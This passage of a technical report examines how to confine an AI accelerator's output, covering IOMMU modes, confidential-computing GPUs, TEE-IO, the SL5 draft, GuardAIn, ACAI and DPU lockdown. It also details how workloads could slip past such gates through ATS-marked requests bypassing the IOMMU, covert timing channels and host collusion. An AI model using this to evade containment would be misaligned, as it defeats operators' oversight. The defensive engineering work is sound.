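This happens easily because ordinary memory allocators place small items next to each other. Rajapaksha and colleagues give the example of a page whose first half receives data from a drive while the second half holds a network packet of up to 1,500 bytes. Each device can then access the other's data. In their tests of a different weakness, some of the leaks came from shared pages.

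The direct remedy is to start the staging buffer on a page boundary, extend it to the end of its last page and put nothing else in those pages. Results can still sit side by side inside the buffer, since the accelerator produced all of them and the gate will check them all. Giving every 100-byte result its own 4 KiB page would use about 41 times as much memory and would be worthwhile only if the results came from accelerators that must not read each other's output.

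The other remedy is to let the device use only a fixed set of pages and have the CPU copy data between those pages and the places where programs need it. Linux uses such pages, called bounce buffers, for devices it treats as untrusted. Copying reduces throughput at high speeds. Feng and colleagues measured a loss of 23 to 24 per cent of network bandwidth in confidential VMs that work this way. The loss would hardly be noticeable for a chatbot's two-kilobyte answers. The gate already copies each result when it releases it, so the staging buffer gives this protection without extra copying.

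### Settings that let traffic past the IOMMU

Three common settings can leave an accelerator unconfined even when the operator has filled in every IOMMU table correctly. People usually choose these settings for speed.

In passthrough mode, each device address refers to the physical address with the same number. Murphy (2021), in *iommu*, a change to Linux's configuration options, describes the result as unrestricted access with minimal performance overhead. Drivers no longer have to add and remove entries for each transfer, which saves processor time on busy machines. Passthrough is also an easy workaround for faults. The kernel documentation suggests it for problems with AMD's integrated graphics, and a single kernel command-line option makes it the default for every device.

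Linux does not apply passthrough to devices marked as untrusted, which always get translation and bounce buffers. But that label is meant mainly for devices plugged into an external port such as Thunderbolt, so an accelerator inside a server normally counts as trusted. The boot log shows the default mode, but an administrator can change the mode of some devices while the machine is running, so an operator should also check the accelerator's own setting.

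A device that uses **address translation services (ATS)** caches the translations it has obtained and marks later requests as already translated. The IOMMU can forward those requests without walking its tables, which speeds up DMA but also means that it doesn't check the requests against those tables. On AMD processors, according to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025), the only check is whether the device's table entry allows it to have such a cache.

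A device can therefore bypass the IOMMU completely by marking an address of its choice as translated. Westerberg (2018), in *iommu/vt-d*, gave this as the reason for a change to Linux, which had previously turned ATS on for any device that supported it. The change turned ATS off for untrusted devices on Intel machines. Again, this would not normally apply to an accelerator in an internal slot.

The risk from ATS depends on what the adversary controls. The accelerator's hardware normally marks requests as already translated, and a program running on the accelerator probably cannot forge that mark, so ATS may be acceptable if the aim is to contain a misbehaving workload. An operator who worries about altered accelerator firmware should turn ATS off or turn on ACS translation blocking, which makes a switch port reject requests that carry the mark.

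On some machines the operator has no such choice. Chen's *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices* proposes Linux changes for devices that need ATS even when the IOMMU is in passthrough mode. These devices include some NVIDIA GPUs and devices that use CXL.cache, which lets them keep copies of host memory in their own caches. The CXL standard, as quoted in *PCI* (Chen, 2026), requires CXL.cache devices to get physical addresses from the host through ATS. Confining these accelerators' writes depends partly on their own hardware and firmware.

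In *PCI*, a reply to that proposal, Gunthorpe (2026) wrote that security requires, at a minimum, that ATS be off when a device is in a blocking domain, which permits nothing. According to the same exchange, Linux's Intel driver turns ATS on when it first detects a device, without waiting for a domain that needs it. A gate that cuts off a suspect accelerator by moving it to a blocking domain should therefore confirm that ATS is off.

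When Access Control Services (ACS) are off, devices on the same PCIe switch can exchange data without going through the IOMMU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel therefore avoids handing out device addresses that overlap with other devices' windows. Otherwise, a write meant for host memory could end up in another device.

Operators turn ACS off because the detour can be very slow, as Liang Yan's tests with a GPU and a network card showed. The slow part seems to be sending traffic up from a switch and back down through it, so the IOMMU's checking may not be the main cause. When the two devices did not share a switch, their traffic still had to go through the processor, but it reached 250 to 255 gigabits a second, even in a virtual machine. That was about three times the speed of the detour from a shared switch. If an application needs direct transfers with an IOMMU check,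 separating the devices might be faster than redirecting traffic within a switch.

In those tests, combining ATS with another ACS setting, "direct translated", restored full speed in a virtual machine. The setting lets a switch forward already translated requests straight to the other device. The data then go through neither the ACS check nor the IOMMU check, even though both features are enabled. An audit that only confirms that they are enabled would miss this.

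In *PCI*, Sagar proposed a Linux boot option that controls each part of ACS separately for chosen devices. An operator could use it to keep redirection on for accelerators and off for a pair of drives. According to the merged version of *PCI*, the kernel cannot work out the correct settings for a given machine by itself. The option's description warns that it may remove isolation between devices.

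### Taking permission away

Drivers often grant a device access to a buffer for one transfer, then withdraw it by removing the entry from the page tables. The IOTLB may still hold a copy of that entry, and the IOMMU will keep using the copy until software tells it to discard it. Discarding a cached translation is called invalidation.

In strict mode, Linux invalidates the translation as part of removing a mapping, and only then makes the memory available for other uses. Rajapaksha and colleagues put the delay at several thousand processor cycles and attribute it to the steps involved in invalidation. Software places a command in a queue in memory, and the IOMMU has to fetch it and may then have to clear up to three further caches that hold parts of the page tables.

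In deferred mode, also called lazy mode, Linux collects these commands and clears the whole cache at once, every 10 milliseconds or after 256 requests. Murphy's configuration text sets this mode as the default on Intel and AMD machines. According to that text, devices may still be able to access memory for some time after the driver has unmapped it. Deferred mode is still much safer than passthrough, where devices can always access all memory.

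Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrated this gap on an emulated computer. The kernel gave a storage device a page that a malicious network card had just finished using. The card's old translation for that page was still in the cache, so the card was able to read the storage device's data.

If the kernel reuses a former staging page in the outgoing area, the accelerator can also write unchecked output there until the next clearing. If each of the 256 requests covers one 4 KiB page, up to 1 MiB of memory remains exposed. Over a link that carries 32 gigabytes a second, an accelerator can fill that much memory in about 33 microseconds, and the exposure can last 300 times as long.

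Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a hardware fix that adds one bit to each IOTLB entry. When a driver withdraws access, the kernel switches the bit off and the IOMMU immediately stops using the entry, so the slow clearing can wait for the next batch. In their tests, this gave 12.7 per cent higher throughput than strict mode with the same protection. They ran the tests in QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, after confirming that the existing modes ranked similarly on real servers. The percentage could be quite different on a physical chip, and processor makers would have to change their IOMMUs before anyone could use the fix.

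Software alone may recover much of the loss. *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) keeps strict mode but changes how Linux uses it. The project's code page, xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, reports near-zero overhead for network cards from three changes. The kernel gives each ring of buffers a continuous range of device addresses, removes permissions in batches, and clears the caches of intermediate tables only when the tables' structure has changed. The IOTLB still misses often, but each miss takes less time to handle.

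The best approach for a staging buffer is to keep it mapped while the service is running, so that no stale translation can arise. Permission changes only when the service stops or the accelerator moves to another customer. Strict mode then adds a few microseconds at most, so a gate has no reason to use deferred mode. Because the buffer stays mapped, the accelerator can change a result while the gate is reading it, and the release step has to deal with this.

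ATS makes it harder to withdraw a device's access to memory because the device's own cache must also be cleared. Chen explains in *Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets* that PCIe allows a device to ignore commands to clear that cache while it is resetting. Chen proposes moving the device to a blocking domain before the reset and restoring its old domain afterwards. Ethan Zhao objected that some resets begin in hardware, for instance when a PCIe port cuts off a faulty device, and software learns of them only afterwards. Gunthorpe replied that invalidation must never fail, so if a device does not respond, the IOMMU has to block its access to the memory, most likely by disabling ATS and rejecting any request the device marks as translated.

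### Measured containment and cost

Liu and colleagues built a complete system to test whether an IOMMU confines a real AI accelerator. The system combined a RISC-V processor core, an open-source IOMMU and the neural network accelerator NVDLA on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to try out designs. All of NVDLA's memory traffic had to go through the IOMMU. The system ran Linux with its standard IOMMU software.

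The IOMMU blocked and reported all four kinds of error tested: an address with no entry, an entry without the necessary permission (such as permission to write), an accelerator given the wrong domain, and an old translation used after its forced invalidation.

These tests show that the hardware enforces its tables, which is the minimum a gate needs, but not that the tables will be right. While building the system, Liu and colleagues found that the hardware and software used different layouts for the device's table entry, which made every translation fail. This error was harmless because it blocked too much, but one that allowed too much would have produced no faults or timeouts and might have gone unnoticed.

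The slowdown depended heavily on the workload. Processing time rose from 3,052 to 4,324 milliseconds, or 41.7 per cent, for LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It rose from 80,324 to 81,165 milliseconds, or 1.05 per cent, for the much larger ResNet50. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to LeNet making many short transfers and repeatedly setting up and removing buffers.

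The two results differ less in seconds than in percentages. The IOMMU added about 1.3 seconds to LeNet and 0.8 seconds to ResNet50, although ResNet50 ran for 26 times as long. The added time therefore seems to come mostly from managing buffers and from cache misses, and hardly at all from computation. The test system's IOTLB had only four entries and its processor ran at 100 MHz, so these figures are a poor guide to the delay on a server.

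*Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) reports that, in the system it tested, a miss in the IOTLB required three extra memory accesses and could raise the delay of a single transfer by 300 per cent. When the IOMMU could find its page tables in a cache shared with the processor, the total overhead fell below 2 per cent of running time for every program tested.

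A language model's output would probably involve many small transfers, like LeNet's, but without the repeated setup. If the staging buffer stays mapped and the same few pages remain in use, the cache will hold the translations for most writes. Even a miss should be tolerable, because three memory accesses at roughly 100 nanoseconds each add 0.3 microseconds, a small fraction of the time NVIDIA's software takes to submit a copy.

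Servers with many devices may perform worse. Liu and colleagues tested only one accelerator and left competition between devices to future work. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) finds that translation and permission checks can cause delays when several devices share an IOMMU. Large pages also help here because each device then uses fewer entries in the cache.

### The case for a separate checker

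Feng and colleagues argue that an IOMMU is the wrong basis for this kind of protection because it is mainly for translating addresses, with security as a by-product. They object to the overhead of invalidation, the inability to control access to anything smaller than a page, and the complexity of the page tables and the software that manages them. Because the operating system's kernel manages these tables, anyone who relies on the IOMMU has to trust the whole kernel, including its many device drivers.

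In measurements on an Intel server with a 100-gigabit network card, strict mode reduced network bandwidth by 25 to 38 per cent when one processor core handled the traffic and by 20 to 27 per cent with several cores. Deferred mode reduced bandwidth less, but left the usual period in which a device can still access memory after it has been unmapped.

Their alternative, sIOPMP, is a checker on the path from devices to memory that does not translate addresses. It holds a list of rules, each with a memory range, a permission and a priority. A range can start and end at any byte, so a rule for a 100-byte result doesn't expose the memory around it. Each GPU in the earlier two-GPU server would need only three rules, one each for the staging buffer, the command area and the incoming buffer, provided that each region was contiguous in physical memory. An IOMMU using 4 KiB pages needs 16,384 entries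 for the staging buffer alone.

Older checkers of this type could handle few rules because the hardware compared each request with every rule in one clock cycle. On Feng and colleagues' FPGA, the basic design ran at full speed with up to 128 rules and could not run at all with 1,024. sIOPMP spreads the comparison over as many as three cycles and compares rules in pairs, round by round, until one is left, so it can handle more than 1,000 rules at full speed. The extra cycles delay each request slightly but barely affect throughput, because new requests can enter while earlier ones are still in progress.

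Changing a rule is quick as well. The checker pauses the device's traffic during the change, so no request can get through while old and new rules are both in force. Pausing traffic takes 35 cycles, and changing each rule takes another 14. Replacing 64 rules took 909 cycles, whereas a single IOTLB invalidation can take several thousand. Network bandwidth fell by less than 3 per cent.

sIOPMP can also work behind an IOMMU, which translates addresses and uses deferred invalidation for speed while sIOPMP withdraws permission immediately. Feng and colleagues report 19 per cent more bandwidth from this combination than from an IOMMU in strict mode. They measured this on an Intel machine with software imitating sIOPMP's delays, because the hardware exists only as a RISC-V prototype.

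The argument about speed is weak for a staging buffer, which a single device uses with a fixed mapping. Feng and colleagues themselves rate strict mode as good in that case. Page-aligned buffers also resolve most of the objection about small regions. Someone building a gate today can get adequate performance from the IOMMU already in the server.

The objection about trust is harder to answer with existing settings. In sIOPMP, firmware called a secure monitor controls the rules, and the operating system can change only low-priority ones, which cannot override the monitor's. An intruder with full control of the host's kernel therefore could not give the accelerator access to memory that the monitor had denied it. With an ordinary IOMMU, that intruder can rewrite the tables, switch the machine to passthrough at the next boot or turn on ATS. If an adversary may control the host, the operator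 has to move control of the IOMMU out of the kernel, for example into a small hypervisor that runs beneath it, or keep the outgoing area in memory that the host cannot map for the accelerator.

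## Combining the gate with memory protection on the accelerator

An intruder who controls the host can rewrite the IOMMU's tables or have the CPU read accelerator memory directly, which no IOMMU setting prevents. Some accelerators can block such reads. NVIDIA has offered this protection, which it calls confidential computing, since its H100 GPU. It requires a confidential VM on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The mode prevents a hostile host from reading weights and prompts, but it also encrypts the output, so a gate on the host or a DPU can't read the output it is supposed to check.

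### The protected region and its firewalls

In confidential mode, the GPU divides its memory into protected and unprotected regions. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protected region can take up about 90 per cent of the memory. Data inside it stay in plaintext, so the GPU computes at full speed. Access rules, rather than encryption, protect the data because NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory.

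A firewall on the PCIe interface blocks requests for the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Another firewall blocks requests from other GPUs over NVLink. Inside the GPU, once a kernel has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. This prevents the kernel from writing to host memory without a copy command, as kernels ordinarily can. Of the units that ordinary programs can use, only the copy engines can move data across the region's boundary, and their hardware encrypts any data that leaves.

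Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested how well the PCIe firewall hides an H100's registers. They read the entire 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is a risk.

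The mode affects most of the paths in the designer's inventory. The table draws on *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) and on release notes that list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with the mode (NVIDIA, 2025). Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the next one.

| Path | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Accelerator writes to host memory | Data from the protected region arrive encrypted, in pages that the confidential VM has marked as shared |
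| CPU reads accelerator memory | The PCIe firewall blocks reads of the protected region |
| Network card or drive reads accelerator memory | The same firewall blocks these reads, and GPUDirect RDMA does not work |
| Data cross NVLink | A GPU assigned alone refuses its neighbours; GPUs assigned as a group exchange plaintext on Hopper and ciphertext on Blackwell |
| Data leave by a management port | The GPU gives out only basic information about its health |

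The host's administrator can still switch the mode off. The setting is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset, so software in the confidential VM has to check that the mode is on before using the GPU. The software requests an attestation and verifies that the signature traces back to a key fused into the GPU during manufacturing. It then compares the 64 reported measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values. It should send weights or prompts only after these checks pass.

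The GPU also has a "ready" bit that allows programs to run, but this bit is weaker evidence because, according to NVIDIA, the GPU also sets it in a developer mode where attestation fails. That mode turns on performance counters, which can reveal what the GPU is doing.

### One result, from GPU memory to the user

Suppose a language model has just chosen its next token, and the four-byte number is in the protected region. When the system started, the driver in the confidential VM and a processor on the GPU agreed on a master secret. From it they derived separate keys for each copy engine and each direction of transfer. The number then takes the following route:

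1. A program in the confidential VM asks for a copy, and NVIDIA's software passes the command to a copy engine.
2. The copy engine reads the number and encrypts it with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces an authentication tag. Each encryption includes a counter, so two identical numbers yield different ciphertexts.
3. The engine writes the ciphertext and the tag to a bounce buffer, which consists of pages that the VM has marked as shared. The processor refuses the GPU access to the VM's other pages.
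4. The engine writes an encrypted signal that the copy is complete.
5. Software in the VM copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts the number. The check fails if someone has altered the result, or has replayed an old one, because the VM keeps its own counter.
6. The serving software prepares and encrypts the response as usual, then puts the packets in another shared buffer, from which the network card sends them.

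The number exists in plaintext only in the GPU's protected region and the VM's private memory. Gu and colleagues had to infer some of what happens in the first steps, because the part of NVIDIA's software that handles ordinary programs is closed-source.

The host can read the bounce buffer at any time, and so can a network card if the host allows it. Only encryption protects the buffer's contents. Gu and colleagues call it a staging buffer, but it is not one.

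### Why protected code still needs a gate

Confidential mode restricts the host, while a gate restricts the code that produces the output. That code runs inside the confidential VM and can read all the data there in plaintext. Even if every firewall on the GPU worked correctly, a serving program with a planted flaw could collect customers' prompts, encrypt them and send them to any address the network allows. Attestation lets the data's owner refuse code they do not recognise, but it does not show that the code is free of flaws or that nobody has taken it over since it started.

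The value of the mode therefore depends on the adversary. It protects very well against an administrator who wants to steal weights, because it blocks the CPU's access to accelerator memory. An intruder who breaks into the confidential VM through the serving software can still read the weights, and then only a limit on outbound traffic can hinder their theft. For private data, the mode keeps out the company that runs the machine, but the data's owner still needs something to check what the code sends. The mode does almost nothing to contain a misbehaving workload and may make containment harder, since the operator can no longer inspect the workload from the host.

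In this mode, an outbound limit also has to cover everything the machine sends, including data from the host. When the VM loads a model, the weights pass through the bounce buffer in encrypted form, and someone on the host can record them. The recording is useless without the key, but an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long. NVIDIA's software inside the VM holds the keys for the program's own copies, so a compromised program could leak one in a single short answer. If the limit covered only the confidential VM's traffic, the recorded ciphertext could leave through the host, and someone with the key could decrypt the weights.

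Frequent key changes reduce how much a single key can unlock. NVIDIA's August 2025 release did not support them on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs to one VM. In that mode, users could get new keys only by shutting down the VM and starting it again.

Some information reaches the host even if all the code works as intended. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of transfer between the VM and an H100. The GPU and the driver encrypted the contents of the channel that carries management commands but left most of the surrounding records in plaintext. A host could see when commands started and finished, and it might reorder, repeat or drop some commands by changing the pointers in those records.

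Gu and colleagues also logged 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the host could estimate a transfer's size from its timing. A workload could use this as a covert channel, signalling to the host through the number and size of its transfers without sending a packet. They recommend making the handling time constant or adding random delays. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and later drivers may behave differently from the two versions they tested.

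### Inside or outside the protected boundary

Output is encrypted both in the bounce buffer and on its way to the network, so a gate on the host or a DPU can assess it only by destination, volume and timing. The gate can measure volume quite precisely, because AES-GCM adds a tag but does not otherwise change the length of a message. It can therefore block an unapproved address or detect 140 GB of weights leaving, but it cannot detect a patient's name in a two-kilobyte answer.

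The operator could give this outside gate the decryption keys, but the data's owner would then have to trust the gate too. The owner would also need an attestation from it, and anyone who broke into it would get every answer in plaintext.

A gate can instead run inside the confidential VM, after the result is decrypted and before the response is encrypted, so it can read everything without extra keys. However, it shares an operating system with the workload, and code that takes over the VM's kernel can stop the gate or send packets around it. This placement therefore mainly suits workloads that might leak data by mistake.

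Running the gate in a second confidential VM removes that weakness. The workload's VM has the GPU and one channel to the gate's VM, and only the gate's VM has a network connection. *Airlock* uses a similar separation to supervise AI agents. The extra hop requires copying each answer again, and usually encrypting it again.

Even this arrangement depends on the host, which controls what virtual devices each VM receives. A dishonest host could give the workload's VM its own network connection. A confidential VM can also mark its own pages as shared, and the host could read whatever the workload places in them. A gate inside the boundary therefore cannot keep the workload and the host from exchanging data if they cooperate.

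An operator who has to guard against both can use two gates. The gate in the second confidential VM reads each answer and sends approved ones through an encrypted tunnel to a DPU, which discards all other traffic and limits destination and volume. The DPU can confirm that the inner gate approved an answer but can't read it. A workload without the tunnel's key cannot get a packet past the DPU, even with the host's help. The two gates don't control the machine's own storage, so the host could still save data from the workload to a local drive.

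### What the bounce buffer costs

When NVIDIA introduced the mode in 2023, transfers between the CPU and the H100 reached only about 4 GB a second, because the CPU had to encrypt or decrypt everything in software. PCIe can carry 32 to 64 GB a second. At the lower speed, loading 140 GB of weights takes 35 seconds instead of two to four. Transferring a two-kilobyte answer takes half a microsecond, so for a chatbot's output the fixed delay of each small copy matters much more than bandwidth.

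The available figures for newer hardware describe whole workloads. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* compares a server of B300 GPUs, from the later Blackwell Ultra line, with the mode on and off. The server ran Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, and handled between 4 and 256 requests at once. Turning the mode on reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent with inputs of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent with inputs of 8,192 tokens.

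The mode reduced performance by more than 2 per cent in twelve of the fourteen settings, although NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance. The loss averaged about 5 per cent across the seven settings with short prompts, so that is a reasonable allowance when planning capacity for them.

According to NVIDIA, most of the loss usually comes from submitting work to the GPU securely, which delays every kernel launch. The output path contributes too. In confidential mode, a copy that would normally run in the background can hold up the program that requested it, and a language model needs such a copy for every token. The developers of SGLang, the serving software in the test, moved this copy to a separate worker so that the scheduler does not have to wait. A gate that reads each token as it arrives could cancel that gain, so checking tokens in batches would be safer for performance.

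### Letting the accelerator write to private memory

Newer hardware can work without the bounce buffer. TEE-IO, the general name for extending a confidential VM's protection to a device, relies on two PCIe standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a VM comes to trust a device.

Under TDISP, the device first locks its configuration so that the host cannot change it unnoticed. The VM then checks the device's attestation. If the VM accepts the device, the processor lets it use DMA on the VM's private memory. The GPU writes its result straight to a private page, and the hardware at each end of the link handles the encryption.

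*ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, reports that a direct transfer copies the data once and needs no encryption in software, while a transfer through a bounce buffer copies it three times and needs two encryption or decryption operations in software.

The bounce buffer has an advantage for a gate, however. Each result has to wait there until software in the VM fetches and decrypts it, so a designer can attach a check to that step. With TEE-IO, a result can go directly into memory that the serving program reads, without that step. An observer on the host also can no longer count transfers in the bounce buffer, and can measure only what reaches the network.

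The designer then has to create the checkpoint deliberately. One way is to limit the GPU to a few private pages that serve as a staging buffer, and to let only the gate read them. This works if the platform can restrict a device to part of a VM's private memory. If the platform gives the device all of that memory, the serving program and the GPU should share one VM and the gate should run in another. In both cases, the network card must not have access to the GPU's pages, which it might have if it has also joined the VM through TDISP.

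It is easier to tell which hardware is designed for TEE-IO than which servers offer it in 2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also support IDE. Elsewhere in the same August 2025 paper, they describe TEE-IO as still to come, and all the confidential modes in NVIDIA's release that month used bounce buffers. That release allowed only one GPU per VM on Blackwell, a limit NVIDIA has since lifted.

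| Hardware | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | Transfers to and from the VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | Bounce buffer |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Plaintext | Bounce buffer |
| Blackwell B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Bounce buffer in the August 2025 release; TEE-IO possible by design |
| Blackwell Ultra B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's published test does not specify the method |

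Intel's processor version of the technology is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. An operator should assume a server uses bounce buffers until its vendor confirms support for the exact combination of processor, GPU, firmware and driver.

A server with TEE-IO will still sometimes use shared memory. In *Shared device assignment*, a talk on Linux virtualisation, Gao (2025) describes shared-memory access as a transitional solution, but notes that TDX Connect still depends on it when a device starts up or recovers from an error. A gate designed for direct transfers therefore has to cover the shared path too, or a fault could switch the GPU to a route that nobody checks.

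### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

All of these modes rely on the CPU. An attacker who breaches the confidential VM gets the keys and the plaintext, however well the GPU protects its own memory. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's technologies, and note that such flaws require prompt firmware and microcode updates.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for accelerators without this dependence. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the research organisation RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The draft assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion.

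The draft's central requirement is that the accelerator itself control which parts of its memory the host can access. The host must not be able to override that setting, even with full privileges. The accelerator must also revoke the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting its output before it restores access. If either order were reversed, the host could read plaintext in between.

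Accelerators must also identify themselves to one another without relying on the host, encrypt the links between them, and run only signed code, including the firmware and every program in a workload.

Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but this overstates what NVIDIA's excludes. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the mode addresses basic physical attacks, such as a device tapping the PCIe link, and exclude only sophisticated ones. However, the sophisticated attacks are the relevant ones for the adversary described in the draft.

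The draft also warns of composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to leak data. Suppose the host may request one operation that looks up rows in a table, as a language model does for each input token, and another that returns a result to the customer. If the host can choose the table's address, it can point the lookup at the weights and receive them as answers in a customer account it controls. Both operations carry valid signatures, so checking signatures alone would not detect the attack.

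Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware can verify that operations run in an approved sequence. Or the operator can allow only fused kernels, which combine many operations in one program, after verifying that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak data. Fused kernels do not require the vendor's help but are harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and other common workloads, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft's limit on outbound bandwidth would restrict the damage if both defences failed.

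### An accelerator that trusts no host

GuardAIn, which Dhar, Thorens and colleagues present in *GUARDAIN*, comes close to what the SL5 draft describes. They built it by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU). Dhar also led work on Ascend-CC, an earlier design that the draft calls promising. GuardAIn trusts only the NPU and needs no confidential VM. The model's owner and the data's owner each establish a key with the NPU, and the host handles only ciphertext.

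When the host asks the NPU to run a model, the NPU takes these steps:

1. It removes the host's access to the model, the data and the working memory by deleting their entries from its own SMMU, the Arm equivalent of an IOMMU.
2. It verifies that the programs in its task queue are the approved ones, in the approved order.
3. It decrypts the model and the data, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the result with the data owner's key.
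5. It restores the host's access to the result, which the host can then copy out.

The NPU also rejects any request to place the output in memory that is already in use. Otherwise, a host could request an output buffer in the memory that holds the weights and receive the weights when the NPU released the buffer.

Under this design, a model with 125 million parameters took 0.91 per cent longer to run on inputs of about 2,000 tokens, and one with 8 billion took 0.028 per cent longer. The relative slowdown shrinks as models grow because encrypting or decrypting a batch of data takes on the order of 100 microseconds, while a large model computes for milliseconds. The host can still see the model's structure, though not its weights, and only one customer can use an NPU at a time. The design does not cover side channels.

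GuardAIn restricts who can read the output by choosing the key that encrypts it. Even a malicious model could not pass a patient's record to a stranger in its result, because only the patient's hospital could decrypt that result. This encryption also means that an operator can check content on the server only in the NPU's firmware. GuardAIn therefore suits a hospital that distrusts its cloud provider much better than a company that wants to contain its own model.

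### Direct access under trusted firmware

ACAI keeps the confidential VM and gives the accelerator controlled access to it. Sridhara and colleagues designed it for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which calls confidential VMs realms. CCA checks ownership on memory accesses to keep ordinary devices out of realm memory, but the check does not distinguish one realm from another, so a device that belongs to one customer's realm could access the memory of another customer's realm.

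The SMMU could separate them, but on Arm machines the untrusted hypervisor normally programs it. In ACAI, trusted firmware enforces the separation instead. Each accelerator has an unforgeable identity and belongs to exactly one realm. The firmware keeps the accelerator's memory mappings identical to the realm's, and no two accelerators can reach the same protected page. The host therefore cannot redirect the accelerator's writes, whereas with an ordinary IOMMU it could.

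ACAI also confines the accelerator to a designated region of the realm's memory. A gate could use that region as its staging buffer and read results there in plaintext, which GuardAIn does not allow. But the operator has to trust the firmware, the realm's operating system and the accelerator's driver, whereas GuardAIn requires trust only in the NPU.

On average, programs ran with 43.5 per cent overhead on a GPU and 12.1 per cent on an FPGA, compared with no protection on either the CPU or the accelerator. These figures are estimates because no processor with CCA was available, so Sridhara and colleagues used Arm's simulator and a board with an older Arm design. They also ran different programs from those in NVIDIA's and Huawei's tests, so the percentages are not a fair basis for ranking the three designs.

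## Making a DPU the only way onto the network

GuardAIn, ACAI and NVIDIA's confidential mode control who can read an accelerator's output in memory, but not what the host sends over the network. An intruder on the host can therefore still send out anything the host can read. A DPU can limit this, but only if the server has no other route to the network and the host cannot change the DPU's settings.

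### Locking down the DPU

The order of the steps matters, because the host should stay off until the DPU is ready:

1. Make the DPU the server's only network device.
2. Set the DPU to refuse administration commands from the host.
3. Put the server's management controller behind the DPU.
4. Check an attestation of the DPU's firmware and software.
5. Load rules that drop all traffic.
6. Start the host, then allow named destinations.

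*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) requires the first three steps for a DPU that guards confidential data. For the DPU to be the only network device, the host must have no other network cards, no active ports on the main board and no USB adapters. Removing a port's cable is safer than disabling the port in the host's firmware settings, because an administrator can reverse that setting. The design does not cover someone plugging in another card, which it classes as a physical attack, so the operator also needs locked racks and regular inspections.

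The second step depends on the DPU's operating mode. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes for BlueField. In NIC mode, the device works as an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, the default for NVIDIA's DPUs, the Arm cores control the card and its traffic, but NVIDIA still treats the host as trusted. The host's administrator can update the DPU's firmware or switch it to NIC mode, so an intruder with the same rights could remove the DPU's control over traffic.

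Zero Trust mode is DPU mode with restrictions on the host. These restrictions can stop the host from claiming the network port, reading hardware counters, using the diagnostic tracer, installing firmware, and using RShim, an interface for loading software onto the DPU. The operator can set each one individually. NVIDIA's sample command for the mode includes all of them except the firmware restriction, so the operator should confirm separately that the host cannot install firmware.

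A server with a DPU has two management controllers, one for the server and one for the DPU. According to NVIDIA, the server's controller can switch the DPU from DPU mode to NIC mode, and the operator cannot disable this ability. NVIDIA does not support switching directly from Zero Trust mode to NIC mode, and warns that combining the two may cause undefined behaviour. An operator should therefore test what happens if the server's controller tells a DPU in Zero Trust mode to switch to NIC mode.

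Lee and colleagues avoid relying on the server's controller by letting the DPU control it, as Amazon's Nitro system does. The DPU can then reset the host at any time and reinstall its operating system from scratch. The controller's own network port also has to go behind the DPU.

The DPU's controller needs protection too. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide, describes a setup that manages each DPU through its controller over a separate network. It tells administrators to replace the default password, but also to give every DPU under the same management system the same root password. Anyone who stole that password and reached the management network could disable the network restrictions on every DPU in the cluster.

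In the fourth step, the operator or the data's owner confirms what the DPU is running. With IOValve, remote users can supply the DPU's program and verify that it has started. The DPU then accepts no other code or commands until someone resets it. The attested program may still have flaws. *A survey on security applications with SmartNICs* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, 2025) lists third-party modules, sharing between tenants and evasion of traffic inspection among the sources of vulnerability. Lee and colleagues allow only one tenant per DPU, which removes the risk from sharing.

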